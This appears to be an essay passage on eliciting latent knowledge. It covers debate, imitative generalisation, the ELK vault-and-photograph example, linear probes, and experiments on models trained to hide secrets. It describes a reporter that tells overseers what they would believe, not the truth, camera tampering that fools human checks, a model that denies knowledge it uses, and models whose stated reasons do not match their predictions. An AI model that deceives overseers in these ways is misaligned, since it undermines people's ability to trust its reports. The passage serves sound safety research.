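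Searching for a good text is hard in itself. When engineers train a network, they can calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, but they can't do the same for the words in a text. Barnes suggests that people could propose hypotheses and a model could learn to imitate them.

The text may also become too long for anyone to read, because it would have to contain everything the model has learned from its data, most of it irrelevant to any one question. Debate then becomes useful again, because two debaters could quote the passages that bear on a particular picture, and the judge could decide from those passages. An unexplained claim such as "this kind of dog is usually a husky" becomes a claim about what the text contains, which the judge can look up. This resembles the trials in which debaters quoted from a story that the judge could not read.

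The judge doesn't need to know why the rules in the text are true. A text about slinkies might say, without explaining why, that when a slinky hanging at rest is dropped, its lower end stays still at first. If a text containing this rule wins, the judge can infer that the text as a whole fitted the data and seemed plausible to people.

Debate is less obviously suited to judging how plausible the whole text is, because a problem may be spread across many passages. Suppose a text says that Anna is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carl, and Carl is taller than Anna. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. A judge who compares only two statements at a time will miss the contradiction, though an opponent who spots it can show the judge all three. In a text of a million statements, a contradiction may involve hundreds of them, and both debaters may miss it. The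 flaw would then be as hard to locate as the one in an obfuscated argument.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that language may be a poor way to convey some kinds of knowledge. Teaching someone to recognise dog breeds is probably much easier with pictures than with a written description. With dogs, people can at least rely on their own eyesight, but they have no comparable ability to help them follow instructions about how proteins fold.

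Attempts to train models to explain their predictions about research offer some indirect evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone, it reached 77% accuracy. When they also trained it on its own reasoning, keeping only reasoning that led to the right answer, its accuracy was 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was poor, since the model started out little better than chance. The result therefore leaves open whether good reasoning would help.

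In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model in several ways. It reached 77.1% accuracy when it gave only an answer, and about 71% in two versions that first learned from sample explanations and then received rewards for correct predictions. One of these versions wrote coherent reasons, but the other's became superficial, such as that one idea was better because it was "more recent", when the descriptions included no dates. A version that had seen no sample explanations stopped giving reasons, and when the team penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences.

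On a separate set of questions, the version with superficial reasons was the most accurate, at 67.5%. The version that gave only answers scored 63.4%, and the one with coherent reasons scored 61.8%. How good a model's reasons sound may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate its predictions are. If judges reward debaters for giving reasons, the debaters may give reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

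Barnes suggests letting z be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, for example that one neuron detects dog ears and another detects huskies. She compares the benefit to helping a blind person label the pictures. Instructions written only in text would have to explain how to find edges and shapes from the numbers for each pixel. With an annotated network, the person could read that the network had detected pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat.

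A false note could do just as well on the labelled pictures. If the note calls a snow detector a husky detector, the labels still come out right as long as every husky is on snow. People can reject the note only if they notice that ears and fur have no effect on the supposed husky detector. To notice this, they would need to understand how the network works, which is also the aim of researchers who study networks' internals directly.

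### The vault and the photograph

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get at knowledge that a model has but does not report. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions look good only because they tamper with the cameras.

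The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an automated vault that guards a diamond. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. People watching the screen would see nothing wrong, but to predict the picture correctly, the model may have had to work out that the photograph would be there. The aim is to train a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

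*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises two kinds of reporter that training could produce. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a person with limited evidence would conclude.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera works | "It is there" | "It is there" |
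| The diamond is gone and the camera works | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| The diamond is gone and a photograph hides this | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

People can give correct training answers for the first two situations, and the reporters agree on both. If the third situation is included in the training data and the people labeling it are fooled, the human simulator receives the higher reward. The blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that avoiding such mistakes is not enough, because training on perfect answers does not favor either reporter.

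Debate might help people understand what the model knows, so that the photograph no longer fools them. Christiano and colleagues considered this approach and imitative generalisation, and argued that both could fail even if every other objection were answered, because training may find knowledge faster than human-understandable science can. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, only needs to improve the predictions, while science also has to produce ideas that people can follow.

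A model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could be much more expensive to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. In a smaller example, engineers could use Shazeer's gated layers straight away without an explanation of why they worked.

If the same thing happens with the vault, the model may learn about ways of tampering that are missing from the best explanation that available resources can produce. The reporter would then answer every training question correctly but fail to report the theft.

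### Whether the objection is only about cost

One critic has argued that this objection is only about computing power. A careful developer could use enough of it for the explanations to keep up, or could use debate to train the vault's controls in the first place, just as someone who owns a diamond would pay extra for a vault that keeps thieves out.

The reply is that Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that costs only slightly more than ordinary training. If honest reporting costs a hundred times as much, a developer racing competitors may leave it out. The objection is still about cost, though, and the critic is right that a high cost does not make debate unsound.

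But the developer also has to know how large a budget is enough. The reporter may pass every available test at 10 times the usual budget when it needs 100 times, so a developer who stops too early may get no warning. A large enough budget also may not always exist for producing an explanation people can understand. If a learned intuition combines thousands of weak clues, the shortest accurate explanation may be too long for anyone to use, even with debaters to help.

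### Looking for the answer inside the network

Researchers have had some success with easier versions of the problem. A common tool is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in a network's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total separates true statements from false ones in a set of statements whose truth is known. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Mallen and Belrose (2024) showed that such probes can recover correct answers even when a model's output is wrong. *Split Personality Training* describes training a model to have a second personality that reports on the model's internal states.

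*MechELK* (2026) combines tools to locate parts of the network that seem to carry knowledge, test whether they affect the model's behaviour, and then change the internal state to bring the knowledge out. It reports that the method identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was incorrect or evasive.

Methods that use only a model's text are sometimes better at finding a secret than methods that look inside the model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The team compared both kinds of method. In every setting, the best ones worked by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue, which often made it reveal the secret.

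These secrets were easy to put into words once the model stopped denying them, but there may be no way to put a learned intuition about protein folding into words. A probe can still help with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a protein will bind to a drug, but it gives people a prediction without an explanation.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a model learns how answers should differ under weaker and stronger supervision, and people later ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. No one can supply examples of ideal evaluation for questions that are beyond people, so the model has to extend the pattern by itself. It could learn to answer as a very careful person would instead of reporting what it knows.

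Researchers can score these methods only on questions whose answers they know. They can show that a probe works on planted secrets and on facts they can look up, but a probe that detects what people would believe would pass many of the same tests. The best evidence comes from cases in which people would believe something false and the researchers know the truth, such as a staged theft hidden by a photograph in front of the camera. Even then, a model may learn to recognise photographs and miss a kind of tampering that nobody thought to stage.

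In a debate, a probe could give the honest debater new evidence. If the internal state behind an opponent's claim resembles the states that usually accompany false statements, the honest debater can tell the judge. The opponent can then ask how often the probe has been wrong and whether it was tested on similar questions. The judge would have to weigh the probe's track record, as with any forecaster who gives no reasons.
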